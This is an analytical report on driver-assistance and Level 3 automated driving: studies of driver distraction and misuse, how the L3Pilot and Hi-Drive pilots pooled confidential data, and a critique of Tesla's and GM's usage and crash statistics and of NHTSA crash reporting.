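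The Utah result is the most serious challenge to the Volvo and Virginia Tech results, where distraction grew mainly with the assistance on. Reagan and Klauer had no data from days without assistance, so differences in road conditions could account for part of what they found. But road conditions do not easily explain why the first two Volvo groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. The studies also counted different activities as distraction. The Utah total included listening to the radio, while the Volvo total included eating and grooming. With 30 drivers, only 12 of whom remained in the eighth week, the Utah researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

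They also tested drivers on set motorway routes before and after the six to eight weeks. Behavioural tests beforehand suggested that drivers paid more attention with the assistance on than off. Afterwards, drivers using the assistance paid less attention than before on the simpler of two motorway sections, although recordings of brain activity showed no such decline.

### Owners and borrowers

A month or two is short compared with the years people own a car. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) compared Virginia Tech's borrowers with people who drove their own cars for a year. The owners, who were used to their systems, were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the assistance on, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Driver Assistance Systems Cause Distracted Driving* (2019). The assistance did not increase distraction among the borrowers.

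Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers go through a novelty phase, in which they test the system and stay wary of it, before they rely on it enough to do other things. The idea is plausible, but their evidence came from different people in different cars. A U.S. Department of Transportation summary (2019) presents the same contrast as one between types of system. Klauer's later analysis by hours of use is better evidence for phases because it followed the same borrowers over time.

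Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) analysed four sets of recordings in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* They found that drivers did things other than driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the assistance was on than when it was available but off. New users spent longer than experienced users on tasks involving the centre screen and instrument panel. Some of new users' long glances may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the controls, and these should become shorter with practice even if the drivers come to trust the system more.

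The owners' recordings also provide the main evidence on misuse. In *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences*, Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020) examined the 47 safety-critical events that happened with assistance on. In 27 of them (57 percent), the driver was using it in a way the owner's manual advised against. In about half, the driver was also doing something else in the five seconds beforehand. Drivers had both hands off the wheel in 11 percent of the events and were not on a motorway in 13 percent.

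Drivers in the SHRP 2 recordings did other things about as often in ordinary driving, so the 57 percent does not show that misuse caused these events. Among 30 of the owners, assistance was on for about 24 percent of driving time, but that includes time on town streets, so the figure cannot show whether 47 events were more or fewer than expected. Because Kim and colleagues pooled the events from a year of recordings, their results cannot show whether misuse became more common.

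Owners' habits also depend on the system. Streetsblog SF's *Drivers Mostly Men Rely Way Too Much on Those Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes a survey in which Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so not all of this behavior is misuse.

### Skill or complacency

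Researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation. Kim (2026) quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which covers behaviours that may follow a change to the road, vehicle or user and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change". Under this definition, a driver may adapt by learning where the system is reliable, relaxing there and watching more closely elsewhere, or by no longer watching at all, even where the system fails.

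There is evidence of both. The Utah drivers used the assistance less when conditions were demanding, which suggests that they understood some of its limits. But AAA (2022) reports that owners who taught themselves still had gaps in their understanding after six months, and that a small group wrongly believed experience had made them experts. The Tesla drivers' quick nudges fit either possibility, because a driver could nudge the wheel after checking that the road is clear or with a knee while still reading.

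The total time a driver spends looking away does not show where she looks away. In an invented example, a driver does 90 percent of her assisted driving on easy stretches and the rest on approaches to places where the system often struggles.

| Driver | Looking away, easy stretches | Looking away, difficult approaches | Looking away, all assisted driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10% | 10% | 10% |
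| After six months, skilful | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |
| After six months, complacent | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column is almost the same for the skilful and the complacent driver, but the complacent driver looks away four times as much in difficult places, where attention matters most. To tell the two apart, researchers would need glance data from whole trips, a map of where each system tends to fail, and recordings of the same people in their first week and many months later. They would also need to identify difficult places from the road and the system's record, not from the driver's takeovers, because a complacent driver may not take over there.

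## European pilots of Level 3 driving, 2017 to 2025

Level 2 systems require drivers to watch the road, so drivers in the Volvo and Tesla studies whose attention slipped were neglecting their task. A Level 3 system watches the road itself, so drivers may look away. Researchers therefore need to know how often the system hands control back, how well people respond, and how much of their driving they give it when they can choose. Two large European projects, L3Pilot and Hi-Drive, tested such systems on public roads. The projects produced much information about how the cars drove and what people thought of them, but very little about how much driving people chose to hand over.

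### Prototypes instead of people's own cars

If an unfinished Level 3 system makes a mistake while the driver is reading, nobody in the car may notice. Companies therefore test these systems under permits, on routes they choose, and often with a trained safety driver at the wheel. Hiller, Koskinen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The L3Pilot Data Management Toolchain for a Level 3 Vehicle Automation Pilot* that in several cases the law or company rules restricted who could drive, so some participants only rode along.

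L3Pilot ran from September 2017 to October 2021 under Volkswagen's coordination and cost about €68 million, according to Autovista24's *L3Pilot showcases autonomous driving and automotive collaboration*. Its 34 partners included BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Renault, Toyota and Volvo. They planned to involve 1,000 drivers and 100 vehicles in 11 countries, according to Chalmers University's project page, *L3Pilot*. Road tests ran from spring 2019 to February 2021, with about 750 participants in 70 cars. Connected Automated Driving's *L3Pilot* (2021) lists seven countries: Belgium, Germany, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

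The partners tested four kinds of function, one of which parked the car. *Assessing user behaviour in automated driving in the L3Pilot project* gives the speed ranges of the other three: up to 130 km/h on motorways, up to 60 km/h in traffic jams, and 25 to 50 km/h on city streets. The traffic-jam function needed a vehicle ahead to follow, and the urban one handled junctions and turns. If the driver did not respond to a request to take over, the car would carry out a manoeuvre by itself to reduce the risk.

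Weber, Hiller and colleagues (2022), in *Open Data Supplementing Information*, break the participants down by function.

| Participants | Motorway and traffic jam | City streets | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and safety drivers | 143 | 17 | 4 |
| Ordinary drivers | 338 | 0 | 85 |
| Passengers | 0 | 160 | 3 |

No ordinary driver used the urban function from the driver's seat. The 160 passengers could report whether the ride felt safe, but they could not show how a driver takes back control at a busy junction.

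The cars covered more than 400,000 km on motorways, about half of it automated and half manual for comparison, according to *Pressemitteilungen 2021* (2021), press releases from ika, the automotive engineering institute at RWTH Aachen University.

### What L3Pilot found

The project's impact assessment projected fewer injuries and deaths on motorways and in cities, within the systems' operating conditions. CORDIS's *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, the project's official summary, says the benefits will be small if those conditions are limited to good weather and simple traffic. It also calls the results "somewhat inconclusive" because the systems were not yet mature.

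In the published counts of motorway driving situations, the manual recordings contained 26,732 lane changes and 164,497 stretches of free driving or following. The automated recordings contained 25,141 lane changes and 341,045 such stretches. If the stretches were about equally long in both conditions, the cars changed lanes less than half as often when they drove themselves. This could mean that the software stayed behind slower vehicles for longer than people do, but the functions' designs differed, and some may not have changed lanes at all.

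L3Pilot had a good method for judging takeovers. Where a site's safety rules allowed it, an ordinary driver rated the situation immediately after taking over, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10 (uncontrollable). Experts rated the same takeover after the drive. A driver who gives a 2 where the experts give a 7 did not notice how badly the takeover went, and response time alone would not reveal this. L3Pilot's public vehicle data cover free driving, following, traffic jams and lane changes, but include no takeover times or counts.

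Linda Pipkorn, a researcher in the project, told Chalmers that studies of this kind with a real car on public roads are relatively rare because most researchers use simulators. Some questions about how drivers and cars interact were too dangerous to study in the main pilots, so L3Pilot left them to eight supplementary studies with about 600 participants.

Acceptance is the best-documented result, but it is the weakest evidence of future use. In a survey of about 36,000 people in 17 countries, 42 percent said they intended to use a Level 3 car, though few of them can have tried one. People who took part in the pilots were also positive, but they had experienced a prototype in a supervised demonstration. Of the ordinary motorway drivers who answered the questionnaire on the road, 72 percent were men.

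### How rivals pooled their recordings

The carmakers wanted a joint result without showing one another how their unreleased systems worked. Weber and colleagues write that the shared data must not make it easy to compare the systems or reverse-engineer their settings, and that nobody should be able to trace the data to a test site.

*The L3Pilot Common Data Format*, by Hiller, Svanberg and colleagues, reports that each test site in the earlier euroFOT project used a slightly different data format and its own analysis tools. L3Pilot's partners avoided this problem by agreeing on one format before the main tests. It has one file per trip, with separate sections for the car's own signals, lane markings, surrounding vehicles and position. Later steps add weather, map data and labels from video. The format also specifies the unit of every signal, how to fill short gaps and how to mark missing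 values. The partners published it as open source and included only the signals that their research questions required, as the FESTA handbook recommends.

All signals have ten readings a second. That is ample for measuring following distance, but too coarse to show which of two events came first if they were only a few hundredths of a second apart. In ADAS-TO, the driver's input and the system switching off were often that close together.

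Access to the data narrowed at each stage. The company that owned the car kept the original recordings and gave converted files to one or more analysis partners, often research institutes, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. These partners checked the files, labelled the video, ran the project's shared scripts and uploaded only summary figures to a joint database. Evaluators worked from that database and could not see which site a figure came from, although most organisations acted as analysis partner for a few sites and as evaluator for the rest.

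The owners also replaced names with codes. To make each code, they combined details such as the driver's name and date of birth with a secret word, ran the result through a mathematical function that is impractical to reverse, and kept the first eight characters of the output. The owners could still find a participant's trips and questionnaire, but nobody without the secret word could identify the participant from the code.

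### One headway, from the sensor to the pool

The average headway while following shows how this worked. The car's speed and distance here are invented, but the steps and thresholds are L3Pilot's.

1. A car travelling at 30 metres per second records a vehicle 45 metres ahead, in its maker's own format.
2. The maker converts both signals to the common format, and software flags missing or implausible values.
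3. The analysis partner runs a script that divides distance by speed at every reading, which gives a headway of 1.5 seconds.
4. A second script looks for following. Broadly, the car must stay within 3.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead for at least two seconds, with the two speeds no more than 5 km/h apart.
5. The script cuts each period of following into ten-second sections and averages the 100 readings in each.
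6. The partner uploads each average with a code that shows whether the car was driving itself.
7. Evaluators compare all the automated sections with all the manual ones.

The fifth step prevents a few seconds of following from counting as much as an hour. It also produces a very large sample of 150,066 automated and 64,740 manual sections of following on motorways. These sections are far from independent, because a long trip by one driver yields hundreds of similar ones. The published indicators don't identify the driver or trip, so outside researchers cannot tell how many people a result is based on or correct for the dependence between sections.

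Pooling can even reverse a result. In this invented example, two makers' systems both follow more closely than their drivers do.

| | Manual sections | Manual headway | Automated sections | Automated headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 3,000 | 1.4 seconds | 1,000 | 1.2 seconds |
| Maker B | 1,000 | 2.0 seconds | 3,000 | 1.8 seconds |
| Pooled | 4,000 | 1.55 seconds | 4,000 | 1.65 seconds |

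Each system shortens the gap by 0.2 seconds, but in the pooled figures automation appears to lengthen it by 0.1 seconds. This happens because maker B's drivers and cars keep longer gaps and account for most of the automated sections. An evaluator who sees only the pooled rows cannot detect this.

There is no evidence that this happened in L3Pilot, but it could have. Cars equipped for automated driving only in traffic jams supplied automated driving data but no manual baseline, so the makers' shares of the automated data differed from their shares of the manual data. The project had considered a safer method, comparing automated with manual driving within each site and then combining the differences. It kept this method as a fallback because the sites had followed a common study design and merging their data seemed acceptable. Combining the differences would have given the right answer in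 the example, but with the drawback of producing a separate result for every maker along the way.

Confidentiality also affected the comparison of speeds. In more than 40 percent of observations, the speed limit was either withheld, because it could have identified a site, or nonexistent, as on parts of the German motorway network. The researchers therefore grouped the data by speed limit, subtracted each group's median speed from its values, and pooled the groups. This preserved the difference between automated and manual driving within each group but discarded the actual speeds, so the researchers could not express the difference as a percentage.

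Only three sites tested the urban function, and one supplied most of the data. The researchers drew 50 random samples in which the three sites had similar weight, then added a little noise so that nobody could recognise a small site by its repeated rows. They left urban lane changes out of the public data because at least one site had none, so publishing them would have revealed which rows belonged to which site.

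These precautions probably made the project possible, since few carmakers would have given competitors a record of their prototypes' mistakes. But because the public data are averaged across unnamed prototypes, readers cannot tell whether any one of them was dangerous. The dataset also comes with a warning that cars on sale may behave differently, for instance because of later laws on speed and following distance (L3Pilot, 2022).

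### Hi-Drive and the gaps in automation

L3Pilot's cars often handed control back to the driver. According to Hi-Drive (2025), an automated car encounters problems even within its operating conditions that force the driver to switch to manual driving, which is unacceptable in a car for sale. L3Pilot's successor, the Hi-Drive project, began in 2021 and aimed to make these interruptions rarer.

A useful report on a pilot would include the number of takeover requests and the length of the uninterrupted stretches, as well as the share of the journey that the system drives. Suppose two systems each drive 54 km of a 60 km motorway trip at 120 km/h, one in a single stretch of 27 minutes and the other in nine stretches of three minutes, with manual driving in between. Both drive 90 percent of the distance, but only the first gives the driver time to get any work done, and the second makes her take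 over nine times.

Hi-Drive's engineers tried to close the gaps with four groups of technology: communication with other vehicles and the roadside, protection of those messages against attack, precise positioning, and machine learning. Positioning that works without satellites, for example, could keep the system running through a tunnel. The evaluation plan in Hi-Drive (2023) was to compare the availability and performance of an automated function with those of a version that had the added technology and wider operating conditions.

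Hi-Drive had 53 partners and a budget of €60 million. ika's *Hi-Drive Final Event* (2025) reports that 20 teams used 37 prototypes in more than 6,000 test runs, with 1,800 participants. It mainly finds that the new technologies "significantly defragment ODDs", meaning that they make the conditions in which the automation can operate more continuous. ika does not say how many takeover requests the technologies prevented or how much longer the automated stretches became, so readers cannot judge whether drivers would notice the improvement.

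The tests were also better suited to proving that a technology works than to measuring how often drivers would need it. By June 2024, the partners had completed 2,379 runs covering 20,000 km, an average of about 8 km per run, according to CORDIS's *Addressing challenges toward the deployment of higher automation*. The road trials concentrated on demanding, error-prone conditions, and many tests took place in closed areas for safety, according to Hi-Drive's *Final project results*. A team that sends a car through the same tunnel 50 times can show that it no longer hands back control there, but not how often it would do so on an ordinary 200 km journey.

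Hi-Drive used models to estimate effects across Europe as a whole. For safety, Hi-Drive assumed that automated driving had reached 10, 30 or 50 percent of the market and calculated the effects with and without the new technologies. Hi-Drive's *Impacts of automated driving* (2026) uses the same comparison for energy demand, traffic and personal mobility. The researchers calibrated their models with data from the test cars, but the assumed market shares don't measure how often a buyer would switch the system on.

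### Availability is not willingness

How much of their driving people hand to a system depends on two things:

**share of distance automated = share where the system is available × share of that distance on which the driver uses it**

Suppose a Level 3 system could drive 60 percent of an owner's annual distance, but she uses it for only a quarter of that, so it drives 15 percent of her total. In a pilot that instructs drivers to switch the system on whenever possible, it would drive 60 percent of the distance in the same car on the same roads, because the instructions fix the second factor in the formula, the driver's willingness to delegate, at 100 percent.

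L3Pilot's headline figures are an even poorer measure of use. Automated driving made up 200,000 of the 400,000 kilometres, or 50 percent, because the project planned to collect similar amounts of automated and manual driving. The public data also cannot show how much of the driving the system was available for, because partners did not upload driving outside the operating conditions. This is one reason why only 1,808 of the 2,267 hours of motorway data they received reached the joint database.

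The project may have recorded the data most relevant to this report, the times when drivers could have used the system but drove by hand. Besides manual baseline driving and active automation, its scripts labelled times when the system was unavailable and times when it was available, and the last label may have marked driving by hand while the system was available. Weber and colleagues left both of these categories out of their analyses, which was sensible for comparing how people and software drive. Even if those times had been analysed, they might not have shown drivers' own choices, because drivers in a pilot might have been told not to switch the system on.

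A pilot removes some of the reasons owners have for using or not using a system. An owner in a hurry on an unrestricted German motorway might drive by hand because Drive Pilot is limited to 95 km/h, even if the system were available all the way. Someone with a report to finish might choose a slower route because the car could drive it.

A driver who switches on a Level 3 system but keeps watching the road has handed over the driving but is still supervising it. L3Pilot's annotators had labels for where drivers looked, whether their hands were on the wheel and up to three other activities at a time, which is enough to measure this. In owners' cars, the same labels could show whether drivers came to stop watching the road, as Level 3 allows, or fell asleep, which it does not allow.

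Both projects used prototypes, so neither can provide usage figures for the Level 3 cars that people have bought. Those figures would have to come from manufacturers' records or a naturalistic study of owners. Either source would need to include the distance driven with the system on, the distance driven with it available but off, and the number of times it prompted the driver to take over.

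## Manufacturers' own data against independent studies, 2015 to 2026

Manufacturers can use fleet telemetry, the data their cars send back, to measure how much driving owners hand to a system. This data covers millions of vehicles, while most independent studies had fewer than 200. But manufacturers choose which figures to publish, and they rarely publish the share of miles driven with a system on.

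### What the cars record and send

Tesla's cars record how far they travel on each type of road and whether Full Self-Driving is on. They also log collisions, emergency braking, collision warnings and alerts to the driver. To answer more detailed questions, Tesla sends its cars a trigger, much like the rules Virginia Tech used to search its recordings. One trigger recorded a lane change whenever the indicator was on and the car crossed a lane marking, and it captured 877 million of them in just over seven weeks.

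A car can send its data only with a mobile connection and a working antenna, and a crash can destroy the antenna. The manufacturer also decides which data to leave out. For example, the Safety Score that Tesla gives drivers excludes all driving with assistance on and the five seconds afterwards, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. The score therefore measures only manual driving.

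Fleet telemetry usually contains no continuous video of the driver, so manufacturers rely on the car's automated monitoring to measure attention. Tesla reports that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes with Full Self-Driving on came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver, and concludes that drivers were highly attentive. The figure shows only that the monitoring system seldom detected inattention. When the US regulator investigated Autopilot crashes, it found that drivers had passed the attention checks Tesla used at the time without watching the road properly.

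Tesla has better data on where drivers look, but they come from 28,307 lane changes in engineering cars in Europe. Before moving left, 92 percent of drivers using Full Self-Driving made at least one relevant check, compared with 91 percent of those driving by hand. Before moving right, the figures were 92 and 81 percent. Tesla counted a look at the centre screen as a check. The screen shows surrounding traffic, but it also shows music and messages, and MIT's researchers treated most glances at it as distraction.

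### Cars equipped, subscribers and miles

Manufacturers' figures for use measure at least four different things, which are easy to confuse: how many cars have the system, how many people pay for it, how far they drive with it on, and what share of their driving that is. Around 2018, an MIT team estimated that Teslas had driven 1.2 billion miles with Autopilot on, according to Electrek's *Tesla's fleet has accumulated over 1.2 billion miles on Autopilot*. Cars equipped with Autopilot had already driven 1.3 billion miles by 2016, counting all miles whether or not it was on.

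Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that 75 percent of Tesla's North American deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 included Full Self-Driving, up from 55 percent in the previous quarter. Tesla counted 1.74 million subscriptions worldwide, but about half were one-time purchases. Tesla has not said how long monthly subscribers keep their subscriptions.

In a TechSpot article, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco said he relied on Full Self-Driving about "95%" of the time, but nobody measured his use. The headline refers to owners who use the system for 95 percent of their trips, but his is the only such estimate in the article, and he did not mention trips.

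The share of miles a system drives can be much higher among the people who use it than across all new cars. Suppose 100 new cars each cover 1,000 miles a month, and 75 of them come with the system. Of those 75 owners, 25 use it for 95 percent of their miles, 25 use it for 40 percent, and 25 cancel it. The system then drives 33,750 of the 100,000 miles, or 34 percent.

Tesla's total for Full Self-Driving passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (新浪汽车, 2026). Daily mileage rose from 14 million at the start of the year to about 29 million in late April. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* cites GM's claim of 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise by late 2025, from 200,000 users and 500,000 equipped cars. In July 2026, GM expected more than 850,000 Super Cruise subscribers by the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial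 site 金融界 in *通用汽车(GM.N)：有望在年底前实现超过85万名Super Cruise订阅用户* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Tesla Full Self-Driving | GM Super Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| New cars that include it | 75% in North America | No figure |
| Cars equipped | About 2.9 million in the US | 500,000 |
| People who use or pay for it | 1.74 million | 200,000, with over 850,000 expected by the end of 2026 |
| Miles with it on | Over 10 billion | 700 million |
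| Share of users' miles | No figure | No recent figure |

Usable figures for Ford's BlueCruise and Chinese manufacturers' systems are hard to find, so comparisons of current use are largely limited to Tesla and GM.

In Tesla's last row, 29 million miles a day divided among 1.74 million subscribers is about 17 miles each. Tesla says its US fleet has more than three million cars and drives 30 billion miles a year, or about 27 miles a day per car. By this rough estimate, subscribers use the system for about 60 percent of an average Tesla's mileage. But the mileage dates from April and the subscriber count from the autumn, people on free trials probably add miles without counting as subscribers, and subscribers may drive more than other owners. Tesla could calculate the actual share, since it records miles driven with and without the system for every car.

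Tesla's published figures cannot show how much of their driving owners hand to Full Self-Driving. From January to October 2025, Tesla's North American cars drove 1.9 billion miles with the system on and about 25 billion by hand, which puts the system's share at 7 percent. But the first total covers only cars with the newest hardware, and the second includes cars whose owners never had the system.

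### What each side can measure

Manufacturers have a strong case for using their own data to study rare events. In those ten months, Tesla recorded 142 major collisions in 1.2 billion motorway miles with Full Self-Driving on, or one every 8.5 million miles. At that rate, a study the size of MIT's, which covered 112,500 Autopilot miles, would have a 1 percent chance of including a major collision.

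Telemetry is also current, so a manufacturer can compare software versions within months, whereas most of the driving in MIT's 2019 paper involved software that Tesla had already replaced. The rate of major collisions with Full Self-Driving engaged fell by 43 percent between 2024 and 2025 on busy local roads within towns, which Tesla calls urban collectors. But mileage on those roads grew more than fivefold, so the users and their trips may have changed along with the software.

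Independent researchers can describe who was in their sample and what the drivers were doing, and they publish methods that others can dispute. When researchers in the Volvo trial found errors in their coding, they could recode the video. Outsiders cannot do this with a company's summary. Volunteers can record some of the signals that manufacturers collect, as openpilot users do, but they are not a random sample of owners.

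Manufacturers' data and independent studies work best together. GM gave University of Michigan researchers enough telemetry to calculate Super Cruise's share of miles using several denominators. Investigators also used logs from individual Autopilot crashes to study how drivers had responded. In 82 percent of 135 such crashes, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

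### How much safer than what?

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. It has since changed which system, roads and baseline it compares. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) and InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* report two of the older comparisons. Koopman examines the method Tesla introduced in November 2025, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later result.

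| Published | Miles per crash with the system on | Miles per crash, US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.6 million (Autopilot, mostly motorways) | 650,000 (all roads) | 8.5 |
| Late 2024 | 7.1 million (Autopilot) | 670,000 (all roads) | 10.6 |
| November 2025 | 8.9 million (Full Self-Driving, motorways) | 1.5 million (motorways, estimated) | 5.9 |
| February 2026 | 5.3 million (Full Self-Driving, all roads) | 660,000 (all roads) | 8.0 |

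The first two rows mainly compare motorways with all roads. The new method separates motorways from other roads, but it still compares recent Teslas with an American fleet whose average age is more than 12 years. Many of those cars lack automatic emergency braking, so almost any new car would compare well with them.

Tesla also counts different crashes for its own cars than for the US average. For its own cars, it counts a major collision when the airbags or similar restraints deploy. For the US average, it divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Suppose there are 100 two-car crashes, one car is towed after each, and the airbags deploy in half of the towed cars and in none of the others. Tesla would count 200 vehicles for the US average, but only 50 under the definition it uses for its own cars.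 This would make an ordinary car look four times as dangerous as it is.

The federal crash data do not separate motorways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla splits the US average using the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars. The 1.5 million miles in the table is an estimate that assumes Americans' crashes are split between motorways and other roads in the same proportions as Tesla drivers' crashes.

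Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could make its figure for the US average too high or too low, and cites a federal estimate that police never hear about 60 percent of crashes that cause only property damage. Its main reply is that the best comparison is with manually driven Teslas, since all the data come from the same fleet and telemetry. This is right, but manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had a major collision about every 5 million miles on motorways, so Koopman calculates that the advantage falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

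### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla breaks this comparison down by road in its evidence for European regulators. The rates below are major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Road | Share of assisted miles | Share of manual miles | Assisted rate | Manual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Main road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
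| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |

If the assisted miles had the same mix of roads as the manual ones, the crash rate with Full Self-Driving on would be 48 percent lower than in manual driving. Pooling all roads gives a larger difference, 61 percent, because people use the system more on motorways, where crashes are rarer.

The cars and drivers also differ. The assisted miles all come from cars with Tesla's newest hardware, while the manual miles include cars up to about ten years old. People who pay for the system may be older, richer or more careful than other owners. Tesla could compare the same cars with the system on and off. Its study of lane changes did restrict both groups to new cars whose owners had enabled Full Self-Driving.

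That study found 99 percent fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with the system on, while Tesla's figure for all motorway driving is 52 percent fewer. The gap suggests that lane changes made with the system on differ from those made by hand. Drivers may take over for difficult lane changes, or swerve by hand to avoid a crash. If Tesla classes a lane change as manual when the driver takes over halfway, some of the system's failures would also be recorded under manual driving.

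Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to use the system. Tesla states that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation across its fleet, and that its results are not causal estimates. Suppose the system has no effect on safety, crashes are five times as frequent per mile in difficult conditions, and those conditions make up 20 percent of manual miles but only 5 percent of assisted ones. The crash rate would still be 33 percent lower with the system on. Drivers' choices about when to use the system could therefore account for much of the 45 percent difference on motorways, and a stronger tendency to use it in easy conditions could account for all of it.

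Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show Full Self-Driving to be more dangerous than manual driving. That is a reasonable reading of the November 2025 report. The later breakdown by road is more informative, and it makes a large increase in crashes unlikely unless selection effects are very strong or many crashes are missing. It still falls well short of supporting the claim that the system is ten times safer than a human driver. US senators requested proof of that claim in June 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

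### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds beforehand, so its count includes crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. US crash-reporting rules use 30 seconds, and Koopman argues that Tesla's shorter window leaves out crashes in which the driver needed longer to understand what was happening.

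Some evidence suggests that such crashes exist. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering while cruise control stayed on. The crash came less than five seconds later in 43 cases and took longer in the other 12.

Tesla's table contains 382 major collisions with Full Self-Driving on and 12,668 in manual driving, so moving crashes from one group to the other changes the assisted rate far more than the manual rate. If a 30-second window moved 100 crashes from the manual group to the assisted group, the assisted rate would rise by 26 percent and the manual rate would fall by less than 1 percent. A longer window is not necessarily fairer, since it would also count a crash as assisted when a driver took over for an exit and hit another car 20 seconds later. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing its results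 for both windows.

### Crashes the telemetry misses

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and concluded that gaps in Tesla's telemetry left the true crash rate uncertain. Tesla mostly received data about crashes in which airbags or other explosive restraints had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. Investigators also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

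Missing severe crashes could bias a comparison of airbag deployments, though missing minor ones would not. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Such gaps bias the comparison only if telemetry misses a different share of severe crashes with the system on than with it off. If it misses 10 percent in both groups, the ratio between them stays the same.

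Some delays occurred after the data reached the company. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed at least several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The closest thing to an outside check came from the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. According to Tesla, the company and the RDW spent several months confirming that Tesla's collision data correctly recorded whether the system was on, removing duplicates and comparing the data with vehicle records. An audit like this can catch processing mistakes, but not a crash that never reached the database. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that other researchers cannot examine the work because the Dutch approval file is sealed.

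### Federal reports count crashes, not miles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. They must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company has five days to report after it learns of the crash, whether from telemetry, a customer or a newspaper. Since June 2025, manufacturers no longer have to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car, as Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* points out.

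A company that receives more data will report more crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers with limited telemetry may never learn that assistance was on during a crash, particularly if the owner does not mention it. Tesla therefore reports many crashes partly because its telemetry is good, although NHTSA found that this did not fully explain the difference from other makers.

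Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the description of what happened. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds all three, and Koopman says no other company redacts so much. Journalists have tried to recover the missing details by matching dates and places in the reports with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) added three cases found this way. Matching can show that assistance was on shortly before a crash, but not what the system did.

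Companies also do not have to report how far their cars travel. In May 2026, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage to the reports because they are meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA also declined to require independent verification, which it said would delay reports. It can demand mileage in a particular investigation, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

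An increase in crashes is hard to interpret without mileage data. Tesla reported 135 crashes for March 2026 and 236 for July, according to Lambert, an increase of 75 percent. Suppose Tesla drivers covered 600 million miles with assistance on in March. The table shows three hypothetical mileage totals for July.

| Assisted miles in July | Crashes per million miles, March | Crashes per million miles, July | Change in rate |
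|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 0.23 | 0.30 | +31% |
| 1,050 million | 0.23 | 0.22 | None |
| 1,300 million | 0.23 | 0.18 | −19% |

All three are plausible, given how quickly use of Full Self-Driving was growing. Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes have grown faster than mileage. In the first nine months of 2026, there were 536 airbag crashes on motorways, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, and 414 on other roads, 186 percent more. But these counts cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, including Autopilot, while the published mileage covers only Full Self-Driving. City driving also rose from 36 to 42 percent of Full Self-Driving miles, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the system performed as well as before on each type of road.

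### Checking telemetry against an instrumented subsample

Researchers could test a manufacturer's data without access to its whole database. They would fit their own recorders to a small random sample of its cars and compare the two records of the same driving:

1. The manufacturer gives an independent laboratory a list of all cars with the system, including those whose owners have cancelled it. The laboratory invites owners at random until 300 agree.
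2. The laboratory installs its own GPS, motion sensor and cameras facing the driver, the road and the instrument display, and records for six months.
3. The manufacturer hands over its telemetry for every invited car before it sees any of the recordings. Ideally, it does not know which owners took part until then.
4. The laboratory matches the two records by time and compares miles, disengagements, hard braking and attention reminders.

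At 10,000 miles a year, the 300 cars would cover about 1.5 million miles. The results for miles with the system on might look like this:

| Road | Recorders | Telemetry | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 400,000 | 392,000 | 98% |
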